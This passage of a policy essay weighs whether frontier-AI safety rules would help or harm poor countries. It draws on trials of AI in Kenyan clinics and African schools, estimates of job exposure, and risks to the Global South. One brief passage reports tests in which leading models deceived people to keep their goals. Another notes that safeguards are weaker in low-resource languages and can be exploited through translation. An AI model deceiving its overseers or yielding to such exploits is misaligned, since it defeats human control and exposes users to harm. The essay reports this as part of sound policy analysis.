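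Governments in poor countries have little money to remove these obstacles. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt leaves them little to spend on expensive industrial policies for AI, and that they often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. It recommends that they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI. This is sensible advice for a country where most businesses have electricity and internet access. Malawi would also need power lines and cheaper phones, and it would still need money for them even if better governance reduced their cost.

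### How much a safety rule could explain

In April 2025, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, according to the World Bank. Multiplying these figures by the share of people online gives roughly 22 percent of everyone in high-income countries and less than 0.2 percent in low-income ones. This means a person in a high-income country was about 130 times as likely to use ChatGPT. The difference in internet access accounts for a factor of nearly 4, and lower use among people already online accounts for a factor of 34.

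The second factor, low use among people already online, is surprisingly large. If everyone in low-income countries had been online and had used ChatGPT at the same rate as internet users there, only 0.7 percent would have used it. Language seems to explain only a small part of this. Poor digital skills, shared or basic phones and a lack of obvious uses in farming or street trading probably explain much more, but researchers haven't measured how much each contributes. The factor may also be smaller than estimated, because these figures miss many app users.

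Safety rules can explain almost none of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries in April 2025. ChatGPT had a free version and was available in most low-income countries, and the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models didn't take effect until that August. The American order against Anthropic's models came more than a year later. Companies did delay some models for safety testing, but those delays applied to rich and poor countries alike, so they don't explain the gap.

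The World Bank asked firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand for their main reason for not using AI. The most common answers were lack of knowledge and cost, although "laws and regulations" was also an option. None of these countries is low-income, and the survey excluded firms with fewer than five workers, which employ a large share of people in the poorest countries. In a separate World Bank survey of 57 governments, officials from the 24 in low-income and lower-middle-income countries said the main obstacles to using AI in public services were limited skills and internet access, and poor support for local languages.

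A rule can still harm people even if it doesn't explain the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. If a government had cut off every ChatGPT user in low-income countries in April 2025, the gap would have grown only from about 22.1 to 22.3 percentage points, but more than a million people would have lost a service they used. If Microsoft's much higher estimates of AI use are more accurate, tens of millions would have lost it. The cause premise would hold for all of them, and for more people each year as phones and data became cheaper.

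A rule could also worsen companies' existing neglect of small markets. If it adds a high fixed cost for each country, it could push companies out of the poorest ones first. As an invented example, suppose a government requires AI companies to verify users' identities, and handling each country's identity documents costs a company $500,000 a year. In a country with 5,000 subscribers who each pay $8 a month, the company would earn $480,000 a year and lose money by staying. In India, it would hardly notice the expense. A duty to test a model once before release adds no separate cost for each country, so it would give a company much less reason to leave Malawi.

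## What trials in poor countries have found

Trials in poorer countries give good evidence that AI can help pupils learn and clinicians keep better records, but no one has yet shown that it makes patients healthier. Most of the trials were in lower-middle-income countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and India. Only one large trial, of an AI maths tutor in Sierra Leone, was in a low-income country.

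### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. While the officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult checks the notes with OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red warning before continuing but can reject its advice.

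*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI tool and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed the written records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

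A team led by outside researchers, with some Penda staff, then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the group without it.

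Those raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups had very different shares of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

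The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, the model fees come to about $8 for each failure avoided. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. So a benefit too small for this trial to detect could still be worth paying for.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But the tool made no clear difference to how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

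Clinicians often disregarded good advice, which may partly explain the result. The experts judged 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A more capable model would probably not have solved that problem.

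Averages can also hide a few patients for whom the tool matters a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping catch a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Such cases are rare in primary care. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

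Penda is also better organised than most clinics in the region. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple reminders, without AI, to its electronic records. Together with other improvements, these raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. AI Consult might help more at clinics with worse care, but those clinics may have no electronic records for it to check.

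### Two clinics in Nigeria

A trial in Kano, Nigeria, is a reason for caution about studies that rely on written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included 660 patients at two private clinics in early 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading comments from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. No patient received treatment based on the model's advice.

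The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said in 95 percent of cases that the model helped them provide better care. But the doctors found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and about 63 percent of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, from 38 to 36 percent, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless. Fifteen extra tests for urinary infections found one infection, and 27 extra tests for anaemia found one case of anaemia.

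Academic doctors who had not met the patients read the notes for 59 of them and thought much more highly of the revised plans. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The researchers had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority at these clinics, yet in one example its advice on a patient with a leg problem began with her blood pressure. The academics may have been right about the long-term danger, or the doctors on site may have known that treatment was unlikely to work for these patients. Penda's first study also relied on doctors who read records, so it may have overstated the benefit.

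By contrast, Okeke showed in an earlier Nigerian trial that sending one extra doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. But a doctor costs far more than 4 cents per patient, and Nigeria does not have enough doctors.

AI usually does better in tests that involve no patients. Access to GPT-4o significantly improved doctors' decisions on written cases in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, according to *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*. In Rwanda, a low-income country, researchers collected more than 5,000 real questions from community health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) reports that AI systems generally answered these better than local clinicians and at far lower cost, though quality dropped slightly in the local language.

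Funders are paying for medical AI in poor countries before there is proof that patients benefit. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to The Borgen Project. The next month the foundation and two partners committed $60 million to evaluations of medical AI in low- and middle-income countries. These evaluations may supply the missing evidence from low-income countries.

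### Schools

The results in schools are more encouraging. In late 2025 Google and a partner, Fab AI, tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which takes pupils through a problem with questions and hints. The trial took place at 12 schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). The researchers randomly assigned 48 classes, with 1,763 pupils, either to use Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks or to continue with ordinary teaching.

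According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils in the Gemini classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Because teachers used Gemini within normal lessons, extra teaching time is unlikely to explain the result. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials, shows no link between a pupil's group and dropping out.

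This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose AI model can help people in a low-income country. But Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gains last. The estimate is also imprecise because the trial included only 48 classes.

A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, found a similar effect but is harder to interpret. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools who had volunteered for after-school English lessons. Over six weeks in mid-2024, pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4, while a teacher supervised. Pupils assigned to the lessons scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test, and 0.24 higher on the English questions alone.

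The comparison group had no extra lessons, while the Copilot group had up to 18 hours of extra English practice with a teacher in the room. Some of that practice would have helped without AI. Only 64 percent of the Copilot group and 50 percent of the comparison group took the final test. The effect remained positive after the researchers corrected for this, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out one large school.

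The researchers equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. The forum post *Five recent AI tutoring studies* traces this kind of figure to a World Bank estimate that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy each school year. Dividing the gain of 0.31 standard deviations by those numbers gives about 1.5 to 2 years. The English result alone gives 1.1 to 1.6 years. The gain looks large partly because pupils learn little in a normal year.

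Older software has produced similar gains. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in India from before ChatGPT, in which an after-school programme using adaptive software raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations and Hindi scores by 0.23 in four and a half months. This suggests pupils can gain a lot without a frontier model. But adaptive software needs thousands of ready-made exercises, and schools often have to pay for each pupil, whereas Copilot was free and needed only a set of suggested prompts.

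In Ghana, 637 pupils took part in a 2023 trial of Rori, a maths tutor that works over WhatsApp. About a quarter dropped out. On a 35-question test, those who used Rori improved by 5.1 points and the others by 2.1, a difference of about three correct answers. In the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Bets*, Kim and Nagao describe this as a full year of learning for $5 a pupil. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a much larger trial that researchers have since proposed.

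AI can also make pupils learn less. In Türkiye, an upper-middle-income country, Bastani and colleagues had secondary pupils practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. In a later exam without it, the pupils scored 17 percent lower than those who had never used it, apparently because they had relied on it to solve the problems. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

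### Small businesses and farms

The best-known trial with small businesses found no benefit on average. Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. In the first version of the results, the mentor raised revenue and profits by about 15 percent for entrepreneurs who were already doing well and lowered them by about 8 percent for those doing badly. The weaker group seems to have asked for help with harder problems. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, still cites the trial as a leading example of unequal effects.

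In Benin City, too, pupils with better grades and richer families gained most, though poorer pupils also benefited. If this pattern is common, a country's poorest people may gain much less than the national average.

Newer work on business advice is of lower quality. Kim and Nagao say that a Kenyan start-up's tool has helped small traders increase their earnings by turning their mobile-payment records into advice, but they do not compare these traders with similar people who lacked the tool.

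The most useful evidence on farming concerns forecasts of when the monsoon will arrive. Indian farmers must decide how much to plant before they know when the rains will come. The World Bank reports that forecasts in the state of Telangana led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and left others with up to $560 more in net savings. These figures match a randomized trial by Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages. Compared with farmers in villages without the forecast, those who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news invested more.

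The Telangana forecast that Burlig and colleagues tested came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, before the current AI weather models. The World Bank nevertheless describes the Telangana system as AI. The trial shows that a good forecast is valuable, whatever method produces it.

The newer AI forecasts that Pichai mentioned in New Delhi went to about 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. This was a national rollout, not a trial, so its reach alone is not evidence of how much farmers gained. But if the AI forecasts are at least as accurate as the Telangana forecast, they should be useful to many of the same kinds of farmers.

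### Whether the gains needed frontier models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The table applies that threshold to the models in the main trials. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so the table relies on outside estimates.

| Trial | Country's income band | Model | Above the EU threshold? |
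|---|---|---|---|
| Penda clinics, Kenya (both studies) | Lower-middle | GPT-4o | Probably |
| Kano clinics, Nigeria | Lower-middle | A language model from early 2025 or before | Unclear |
| Port Loko schools, Sierra Leone | Low | Gemini with Guided Learning | Probably |
| Benin City schools, Nigeria | Lower-middle | GPT-4, through Copilot | Yes |
| Rori maths tutor, Ghana | Lower-middle | Purpose-built tutor | Probably not |
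| Small businesses, Kenya | Lower-middle | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Monsoon forecasts, Telangana, India | Lower-middle | Statistical forecast | No |

The EU's rule would thus cover several of these models, but it places duties on the developer and does not forbid a school in Nigeria from using Copilot. California's higher threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover GPT-4 and probably not GPT-4o. The American order of June 2026 applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which none of these trials used.

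Most of these trials could not have taken place without frontier AI development a few years ago. GPT-4 was the most capable public model in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by the summer of 2024 pupils in Benin City were using it for free. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Penda was using it in the current version of AI Consult by January 2025.

The same dates suggest a short delay would have done little harm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A six-month delay would have moved GPT-4o's release to November 2024, still before Penda's new version of AI Consult. Penda and the schools needed time to build tools, train staff and find out what worked.

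A five-year pause would have been different, partly because newer models are cheaper. GPT-4 originally cost between 6 and 12 times as much per token as GPT-4o did at the time of Penda's trial. At GPT-4's original prices, the model fees would have been roughly 25 to 50 cents per patient instead of 4 cents, and would have exceeded the trial's estimated savings on antibiotics. Penda also preferred GPT-4o's quick answers to the better reasoning of slower models. Its clinic network benefited from later progress mainly because the tool became cheaper and faster.

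Several open-weight models are already more capable than GPT-4o, and Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch to another model. A new rule on frontier models could therefore do little to remove the abilities these trials tested, and could only delay improvements beyond them.

Those improvements could be important. In Kano, only 53 percent of the model's recommendations would have brought a health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35 percent would have moved it further away. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's own description of each patient, its advice improved only slightly. A stronger model might do better with the same information. Agweyu and colleagues likewise expect newer models to improve on their results.

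### A century's progress in a decade

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is far more optimistic than the trial results. It claims that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mainly by easing shortages of expertise. Poor countries have too few doctors, agricultural experts and skilled officials, and training enough of them could take generations. AI could let less experienced people do some of this work sooner, for example by helping a nurse or technician read scans that now wait for a specialist.

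The claim would be hard to believe as a forecast of economic growth. Income that grows by 2 percent a year increases about sevenfold in a century. A sevenfold increase in a decade would take growth of about 22 percent a year, which the World Bank does not predict and which is more than double China's average during its fastest decades.

Even the claim about expertise depends on governments removing many of the obstacles to AI use, such as unreliable electricity, poor schooling and a lack of local data. The Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing AI, then adapt it to local needs, and only later try to advance the frontier. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries with one.

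The World Bank acknowledges that definitive proof of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is "hard to find." Only 0.2 percent of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The claim about a century thus describes a possibility that depends on many other things going right, and the trials so far are too small and short to confirm it.

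### The case for small AI

The World Bank argues for small AI on the grounds that the most useful tool is often one that fits local conditions. Governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts cases, rather than systems that write text. Kenya's judiciary, for example, has used AI to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to mediators, which helped reduce a large backlog.

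Kim and Nagao give two medical examples. A Nigerian start-up sells a small computer that turns doctors' speech into clinical notes without an internet connection. An Indian app that screens people for tuberculosis from the sound of their cough has tested over 120,000 patients and, they say, increased correct diagnoses by up to 16 percent. These are promising, though the 16 percent figure is the best result rather than the usual one. The World Bank is developing a programme to support start-ups of this kind.

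The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in its second thematic brief, released on 22 November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel said governments could use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. The panel called the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models "uncertain." It thought countries could benefit from narrower systems and adapted open-weight models while effective safeguards for frontier models were put in place.

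The panel also said that data gets the least investment, even though it can be reused more than anything else a country pays for. That fits what happened in Malawi, where about $100,000 greatly increased the supply of usable Chichewa recordings. A government with a small budget could pay for similar recordings and use them with whatever model is available later.

The brief seriously undermines the claim that poor countries will get nothing from AI without the newest models. It is a weaker response to worries about a long slowdown, because the first two options depend on models that others have already built.

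### What a slower frontier could delay

Small tools often derive from the work of frontier companies, as Uganda's Sunflower did. If a safety rule slowed those companies, local developers could have worse free models to build on years later, and few people would connect that harm with the rule.

Better frontier models do not guarantee better free ones, however. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020. Companies have mostly chosen this themselves, as Meta did when it became more cautious about releasing the weights of its best models. Small AI could therefore be set back even if governments never slowed the frontier.

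The stronger reply is that AI could help people who never use it. In Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Elsey and Emerson describe new drugs, diagnostic tools, hardier crops and better weather forecasts as AI's most promising contributions to poor countries. They note that neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12 percent of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1 percent of research spending. AI could shorten the search for treatments that companies now have little reason to pursue. They also report that text-message weather services have raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 percent, though that figure is not specific to AI.

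Better research tools would not change which diseases are profitable. If AI halved the cost of research on every disease while budgets stayed the same, scientists could do twice as much work on neglected diseases, but those diseases would still receive less than 1 percent of the spending. Elsey and Emerson expect drug discovery to keep favouring commercial markets unless funders pay companies to do otherwise. They also advise funders to pay for delivery systems along with AI tools.

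Their main doubt is whether poor countries stay poor chiefly because of disease, heat and poor soil, the problems where AI looks most helpful. Bad government and the loss of export industries could matter more, and AI might make both worse. They think such harms could outweigh the gains in health and farming.

That conclusion rests mostly on economic history and theory, and Elsey and Emerson themselves call for formal modelling of how AI might affect trade. It also bears more on whether poor countries will catch up with rich ones than on whether poor people will benefit. They mention M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that spread in Kenya. It reduced poverty and helped families through hard times, but there is much less evidence that it raised productivity across the economy. A rule that delayed a drug or a forecast with the same modest effect would do real harm.

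Elsey and Emerson do not focus on superintelligence, and someone who shares Amodei's expectations about curing most diseases would predict much larger gains from frontier AI than they do. The trials can't settle that disagreement because they tested AI tutors and advisers built on models that are already old.

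## Jobs lost and dangers faced in poor countries

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income countries. These figures don't include jobs in industries that AI could prevent poor countries from building. AI also brings dangers beyond job losses, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. People who use the development argument usually mention only the gains, but its benefit premise should subtract the losses from those gains.

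### How researchers measure the risk to jobs

The World Bank's estimate relies on an index from the International Labour Organization and a Polish research institute. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes how the index was built. Its developers started with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations. They scored how far generative AI could automate each task, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert judgement and an AI model. They then calculated each occupation's average score and how much its scores varied between tasks.

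Suppose a data-entry clerk has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 out of 1, and a manager has four that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The clerk's average is 0.65 with little variation, so AI could take over most of the job. The manager's average is 0.5, but two of the tasks still need a person, so AI is more likely to assist the manager than replace them. Researchers get a country's figure by adding up how many people work in each kind of occupation.

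By one estimate, AI could make workers more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. In low-income countries, AI could largely automate the jobs of less than 3 percent of workers, because few people there work in offices.

The scores measure what AI could technically do, and employers may not use it that way. They are also calculated as if a clerk in Mali did the same tasks as a clerk in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do far fewer analytical tasks, even within the same occupation. The scores therefore probably overstate both the risks and the potential benefits of AI in poor countries.

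In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to AI in some way, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so just 1.2 percent of Malian workers could use AI in a job where it would matter. Office workers with the most replaceable jobs, however, are mostly online even in poor countries. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore conclude that the disruption may arrive before the productivity gains. That is plausible, although low wages give a Malian employer less reason to replace a clerk with software.

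The few jobs at risk are often among the best available. The World Bank reports that in Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Clerical work helped many women in today's rich countries enter the workforce, but in poor countries AI may replace clerical jobs before many women have had the chance to take them.

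So far, the losses outside rich countries look small but uneven. World Bank researchers studied online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries, with no clear effect elsewhere. In South Asia, however, generative AI reduced monthly listings by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Online advertisements don't cover most work in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of workers are self-employed.

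### Growth through exports

Many countries that escaped poverty began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, such as clothes and toys. The exports paid for imported machinery and gave farm workers better-paid jobs, and managers learned skills they later used in more advanced industries. Automation in rich countries threatens this path because it makes cheap labour less valuable.

Suppose the labour to sew a shirt costs $4 in Ohio and $1 in Ethiopia, and shipping from Ethiopia costs another $1. An American buyer saves $2 by importing the shirt. If a robot lowers the cost of sewing in Ohio to $1.50, the Ethiopian factory loses the order, even though no machine has replaced any workers there.

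Job losses from AI in manufacturing are still mostly a forecast. Factories have used robots for decades, and Bangladesh and Viet Nam became major clothing exporters in that time, partly because machines handle soft fabric badly. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, which it considers the most likely, AI could automate or assist with about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If AI can also do routine manual work, the share would exceed 50 percent and include many factory and farm jobs.

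Most low-income countries have few manufactured exports to lose. Burundi, for example, mainly exports gold, coffee and tea. But AI might reduce its chance of industrializing through garment exports, as Bangladesh did. Employment statistics wouldn't show that loss, because the jobs would never have existed.

### Call centres

Services are a newer version of the same path. India and the Philippines have created many jobs answering calls and processing paperwork for foreign companies. Chatbots can now do some of this work, so call centres are an early test of whether AI will close the path.

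So far, the Philippine industry is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the country's wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million in 2025. The industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers that year (roughly 3 percent). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that a separate association of contact centres also recorded growth, to 1.68 million full-time employees. Both associations have an interest in making the industry look healthy, but it would be hard to hide a collapse on the scale many people predicted.

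AI may help the outsourcing industry by making its workers more productive, which gives foreign companies a reason to send them more work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. With that gain, employment would rise only if the amount of work sent to the Philippines grew by more than 15 percent.

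Better translation could bring in some of that extra work. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that people can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. But software that lets a Filipino agent serve a customer in Japan may soon be able to serve that customer without the agent.

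The Philippine outsourcing industry appears to expect fewer new jobs. Export revenue is still rising but employment growth is slowing, according to Ammachchi (2026) in *The Philippine Paradox*. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of the industry association, said its strategy had shifted from adding workers to building skills for AI and higher-value services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, but other studies it cites found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect.

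The Philippine experience is only partly reassuring for low-income countries, because the Philippines already has foreign clients and a large trained workforce. A new industry in Malawi, where English is also an official language, would have to compete with established suppliers that need fewer new workers to handle extra calls.

Most AI safety rules would not protect these jobs. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, for example, does not make it less able to answer a bank's phones. A long slowdown in AI development would preserve some jobs for a while, but it would also delay medical and educational tools.

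### Six risks for the Global South

Abungu, a researcher who coordinates a programme on AI safety governance, and four co-authors make a broader case for concern. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six risks:

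- a harsher economy, as automation erodes the advantage of cheap labour
- more damaging armed conflict
- repressive governments that are harder to remove
- manipulation of the public on an unprecedented scale
- deeper subordination of local cultures
- catastrophe caused by AI that does not act on human values, possibly including human extinction.

They argue that developing countries are especially vulnerable because many have weak institutions, frequent wars, economies that depend on cheap labour and populations that trust technology. These weaknesses are mostly well documented, but how future AI will interact with them is much less certain, and some of the risks have better evidence than others. Slower job growth in the Philippines and the fall in outsourced freelance work make the economic risk credible but don't show how large it is.

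**Armed conflict.** Africa had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and automated weapons have already reached the continent. UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone that could attack without a link to its operator, though it is unclear whether it ever did so. Ethiopia's government used armed drones with human operators in the Tigray war. Most AI safety rules would do little about this danger. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the software that guides a small drone needs far too little computation to fall under rules for frontier models.

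**Repression.** There is good evidence that governments use AI for surveillance. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import tools such as facial recognition after political unrest. Ugandan police said in 2020 that they had used Huawei cameras to track down protesters. It is harder to establish whether AI makes such governments last longer. A frontier model could help them by reading millions of private messages, which once required a large secret police force. But facial recognition is a specialised and fairly old technology, so a rule about frontier models would not have affected the cameras in Kampala.

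**Manipulation.** Abungu and colleagues cite Myanmar, where the share of people online rose from less than 1 percent in 2011 to about 44 percent in 2020. Hate speech and false stories spread on social media and worsened ethnic violence. In early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers checking posts. The Myanmar case involved social media, but chatbots can persuade people too. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss politics with AI models and found that extra training made the models considerably more persuasive and less accurate. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a low-income country. Africa has one active fact-checking organisation for every 23 million people, while Europe has one for about every 5 million, which suggests that false claims would be challenged less often in Africa.

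**Culture.** Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. One small experiment can't show that whole cultures will decline. Safety rules don't usually address this harm, and better data in local languages would probably do more to prevent it.

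**Catastrophe.** By the end of 2024, researchers had shown in controlled tests that some leading models would deceive people to keep their goals. This supports the claim that developers don't fully control their models, but it falls far short of showing that AI would cause human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so weak institutions would not make it worse for poor countries. These countries have a particular complaint about fairness, because their people bear the same risk with less influence over it and may get a smaller share of the benefits. A lesser disaster could hit them harder, for instance by interrupting the trade that food importers depend on.

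Of the six risks, rules on frontier models most directly address catastrophe. Rules that require companies to test and monitor their models could also reduce some kinds of manipulation. Anyone who cites all six risks as reasons for a compute threshold therefore overstates what a threshold would do.

### Resilience at home and abroad

Part of the mirror argument is that good defences in rich countries do not make a dangerous model safe to release everywhere. The model, or a weapon someone makes with it, can cross borders more easily than vaccines, well-equipped hospitals and security engineers can.

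By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries. An engineered virus could spread as widely as Covid-19, and vaccines available elsewhere would do little to protect a country that had to wait a year for them.

However, countries with weak institutions do not always suffer more deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that low-income countries had only 4 percent of the world's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, well below their share of the world's population. The estimate is uncertain because few of these countries keep complete death records. Their young populations probably protected them from Covid-19, which mainly killed the old, but would not protect them from a virus that killed children.

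Cyber defence depends heavily on skilled people. In February 2024 Malawi stopped issuing passports after what President Lazarus Chakwera described as a cyberattack on the immigration department. He said the attackers had demanded a ransom, which the government would not pay. Many Malawians need passports to work abroad, so the stoppage affected people outside the department too. A country with more security engineers could expect to recover sooner.

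Poor countries can copy or buy some defences. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, a clinic in Malawi can install the same update as a hospital in London. This is a serious objection to the argument, because a few large companies write most of the software that everyone uses. But the clinic needs a licensed copy, an internet connection and someone who installs updates. Disease surveillance, emergency planning and public trust are even harder to copy or buy.

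Buying protection can also create dependence. Suppose a group of towns tries to set up a digital bank, and criminals keep using AI to break into it. The towns could buy a secure system from a foreign company, but they would not develop the skills to run their own, and the company could raise its prices once they relied on it.

Resilience also varies widely within the Global South. India makes many of the world's vaccines and has a large software industry, so it may be able to manage a model that is too dangerous for the Democratic Republic of Congo.

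### Safeguards in less common languages

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of the training and testing is in English. The refusals often carry over to other languages, but less reliably to those in which a model was trained on little text. In 2023 Deng and colleagues found that, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less common languages as in widely used ones.

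The gap between safeguards in English and in other languages may have narrowed. In 2025 a group of government AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards were usually only slightly weaker in languages other than English, although protection against deliberate misuse was the least reliable. Ten languages are a small sample, and most African languages have far less digital text than Swahili.

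When a chatbot's safeguards are weak in a particular language, speakers of that language get worse protection, for example when someone in distress asks about self-harm. People elsewhere are also less safe, because anyone with a translation tool can exploit these weak safeguards without speaking the language. So even a company that sells nothing in Malawi has a reason to test its model in Chichewa.

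This is one of the better arguments for a stricter rule on behalf of poor countries. A government could require companies to test their safeguards in more languages before release, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But if the rule applied only to languages that a company officially supports, the company could avoid testing the smallest ones by dropping support for them.

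### When vulnerability justifies a rule

The opposite argument is that poor countries need strict rules most because they are more vulnerable. Vulnerability makes an effective rule more valuable, but it can't make an ineffective rule worthwhile. For example, if a poor country expects $50 million of harm a year from an AI model and a less vulnerable country of the same size expects $10 million, a rule that prevents a fifth of the harm saves $10 million a year in the first country and $2 million in the second, while a rule that prevents none of it saves nothing in either.

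The fraction f depends on whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a government restricts one company's model while an equally capable open-weight model is available, criminals will download the open-weight one. If the open-weight model appears six months later, the rule gives software companies six months to repair flaws, and some of the repairs will reach Malawi. But a ministry with no money to replace its old computers will be nearly as exposed after those six months as it was before.

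## How compute thresholds and licences affect poor countries

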